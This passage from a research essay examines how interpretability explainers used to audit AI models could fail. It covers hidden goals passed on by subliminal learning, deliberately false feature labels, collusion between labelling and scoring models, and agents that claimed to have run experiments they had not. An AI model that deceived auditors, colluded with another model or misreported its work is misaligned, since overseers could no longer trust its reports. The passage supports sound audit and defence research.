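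A student can pick up another model's trait without seeing anything that model has written. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge that had been made to prefer one animal scored them. The student's preference moved towards that animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred another. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge can also pass on a trait just by choosing the better of two answers.

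Explainers train on similar signals. The Claude verbaliser learns first from another Claude model's text, then from the scores of a reconstructor that started as a copy of the target. If the target has a hidden goal, the verbaliser and reconstructor may both have it from the start, and subliminal learning adds little. Subliminal learning matters more if an auditor starts the explainer from an older version of the target without the goal. Training that explainer on the target's text, or on scores from a copy of the target, might give it the goal.

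This is only a possibility, because the experiments were mostly about animal preferences and did not involve explainers. Auditors could test for it by running the same behavioural tests on the explainer before and after training, and by comparing the explainer with one trained by a neutral scorer. Keeping the target and its copies out of the explainer's training would be safer but might make the explainer less accurate.

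### Labels that are wrong on purpose

In *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (2025), language models instructed to mislead produced false feature labels that still scored well. This does not show that explainers deliberately mislabel features without being told to.

A wrong label alone is not evidence of intent to deceive. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a FAR.AI talk, describes research agents that reported running ablation studies when their code showed they had not. The agents may have confabulated. Deliberate mislabelling would be more plausible if an explainer labelled harmless features correctly but repeatedly failed on equally simple ones that would count against the target model.

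Agreement between a labeller and a scorer from the same family is weak evidence against any of these failures. Suppose half of a set of labels are right and a scorer approves 90% of the right ones. If an independent scorer approves 20% of the wrong ones, a label it approves has an 82% chance of being right (0.9/(0.9 + 0.2)). If a related scorer misses more of the mistakes and approves 70% of the wrong labels, the chance falls to 56%. If the two models collude to pass off false labels and the scorer approves 90% of the wrong ones too, the chance is 50%, the same as without the scorer.

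Using one model to write and score explanations is nevertheless common. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), for example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did both.

One useful control is to give the scorer explanations written for other features. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) did this for 49 features of GPT-2. A commercial model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it was given each feature's own explanation and at 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled. This rules out a scorer that gets good results without using the explanation, but a false label that both models read in the same way can still pass the control, because it can predict activations better than a label from a random feature.

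Barez and colleagues recommend that human experts review a random sample of explanations, such as 5%, without knowing which ones an automated check has flagged. This should reveal widespread errors but may miss a few deliberate ones. If an explainer mislabelled 20 features, a 5% sample would have a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of including at least one of them, and the reviewer would still have to notice the mistake.

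They also suggest looking more closely at features whose descriptions concern safety. A deliberately mislabelled feature would probably have a harmless description, so this check would miss it. It would be better to choose features by measurement, for example those that are unusually active when the target behaves badly, and then change their activations to see the effect. Barez and colleagues also recommend such causal tests, along with testing the explainer on features whose correct descriptions are already known.

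### Whether a weaker or unrelated model could do the work

An older, weaker model might be a safer explainer because it is less likely to share a new model's hidden goal or particular mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of just 0.07 between frontier and small open-weight judges, presumably in part because the small judges make many extra mistakes. Adding the small judges to the six frontier judges raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%.

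There is better evidence that a stronger model can learn from a weaker one. Goel and colleagues trained small models on a task and then trained larger ones on the small models' answers. On average, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the small models. The larger models improved more on tasks where their mistakes had differed more from the small models' mistakes, but this relationship was much weaker after the researchers adjusted for the difference in accuracy. The small models had the advantage of being trained for each task, and the researchers did not test whether they could explain the larger ones.

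A strong model can also learn to be easier to follow. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had a frozen weak model write random parts of a strong model's solutions during training. The strong model succeeded only if the weak one could continue its work. On school-level maths problems, the strong model learned to avoid jargon while staying accurate. Tandem training makes a model's written reasoning easier to understand, but not necessarily its activations.

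More capable models seem to be better at describing internals. *FADE* (2025) reports that stronger explainers write better feature descriptions. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the weakest explainer, Qwen3-Coder-30B, scored 0.25 for its descriptions, compared with 0.46 to 0.59 for the others. It came closer to the others when choosing which of five general roles a component had, getting 67% right compared with their 74% to 79%.

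Being unrelated to the target was less of a handicap for agents that ran experiments and read the results as text and numbers. Khan and colleagues also tried two such agents on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of its ten components, while GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. The agents did not need to share Llama's coordinates, unlike the unrelated explainers that did poorly when they received activations directly. Both agents were far more capable than Llama-3-8B, so the result doesn't show that a weak model could explain a frontier one.

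Checking an explanation may be easier than writing one. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, an open-weight simulator with 8 billion parameters reached a correlation of 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so it clearly used the explanations, though it was less accurate than the commercial model. An auditor could therefore have a close relative of the target propose descriptions and a weaker, unrelated model test them against measured activations. The weaker model might give a low score to a correct description that is too subtle for it to use, so a low score would be a reason for further tests, not automatic rejection.

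### What developers say and what outsiders can check

Anthropic uses Claude models in audits of Claude, but it treats a verbaliser's descriptions as leads and its test with a planted objective as a toy model. In an August 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner write that automating alignment research may speed up progress but that "whether it does is hard to measure". They therefore had their agents work on failures that public benchmarks already measure. No public benchmark measures a hidden goal that nobody has identified. The FAR.AI talk argues that researchers do not yet have the tools to evaluate automated evaluators.

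Outsiders can run some checks with only ordinary access to a model. They can ask it to explain itself, then test the explanation by changing the prompt, for example by removing a hint. They can also compare the target's mistakes with the auditor's using Goel and colleagues' measure, which needs only the two models' answers to questions with known solutions. If the mistakes overlap heavily, a favourable verdict from that auditor deserves less weight.

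If a developer publishes an explainer's descriptions with the texts they came from, outsiders can count the false claims about those texts. They can also have people or unrelated models regrade audit reports with the names removed.

Without the weights or some other access to the internals, outsiders can't measure a feature's activations, patch them or train a verbaliser of their own. They can show that an explanation conflicts with the model's behaviour, but they can't confirm that it describes the right internal cause, because two different causes can produce the same answers on every prompt they try.

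Outsiders can do all of this with open-weight models, and they have already used the public NLAs for Gemma and Llama to measure false claims. Those results help in judging the method but don't give the error rate of a private Claude verbaliser. To help outsiders measure that rate, the developer could run texts and interventions they choose on the private model, then return the activations, the outputs and the explainer's descriptions. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer to run the right model and report the results honestly, unless they could supervise the tests.

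Barez and colleagues recommend that regulators require automated analyses to be reproducible, with the model versions recorded. They also want regulators to re-evaluate earlier findings whenever a developer fine-tunes the target or improves the explanation system. The version records would let a later auditor repeat the work with a different explainer.
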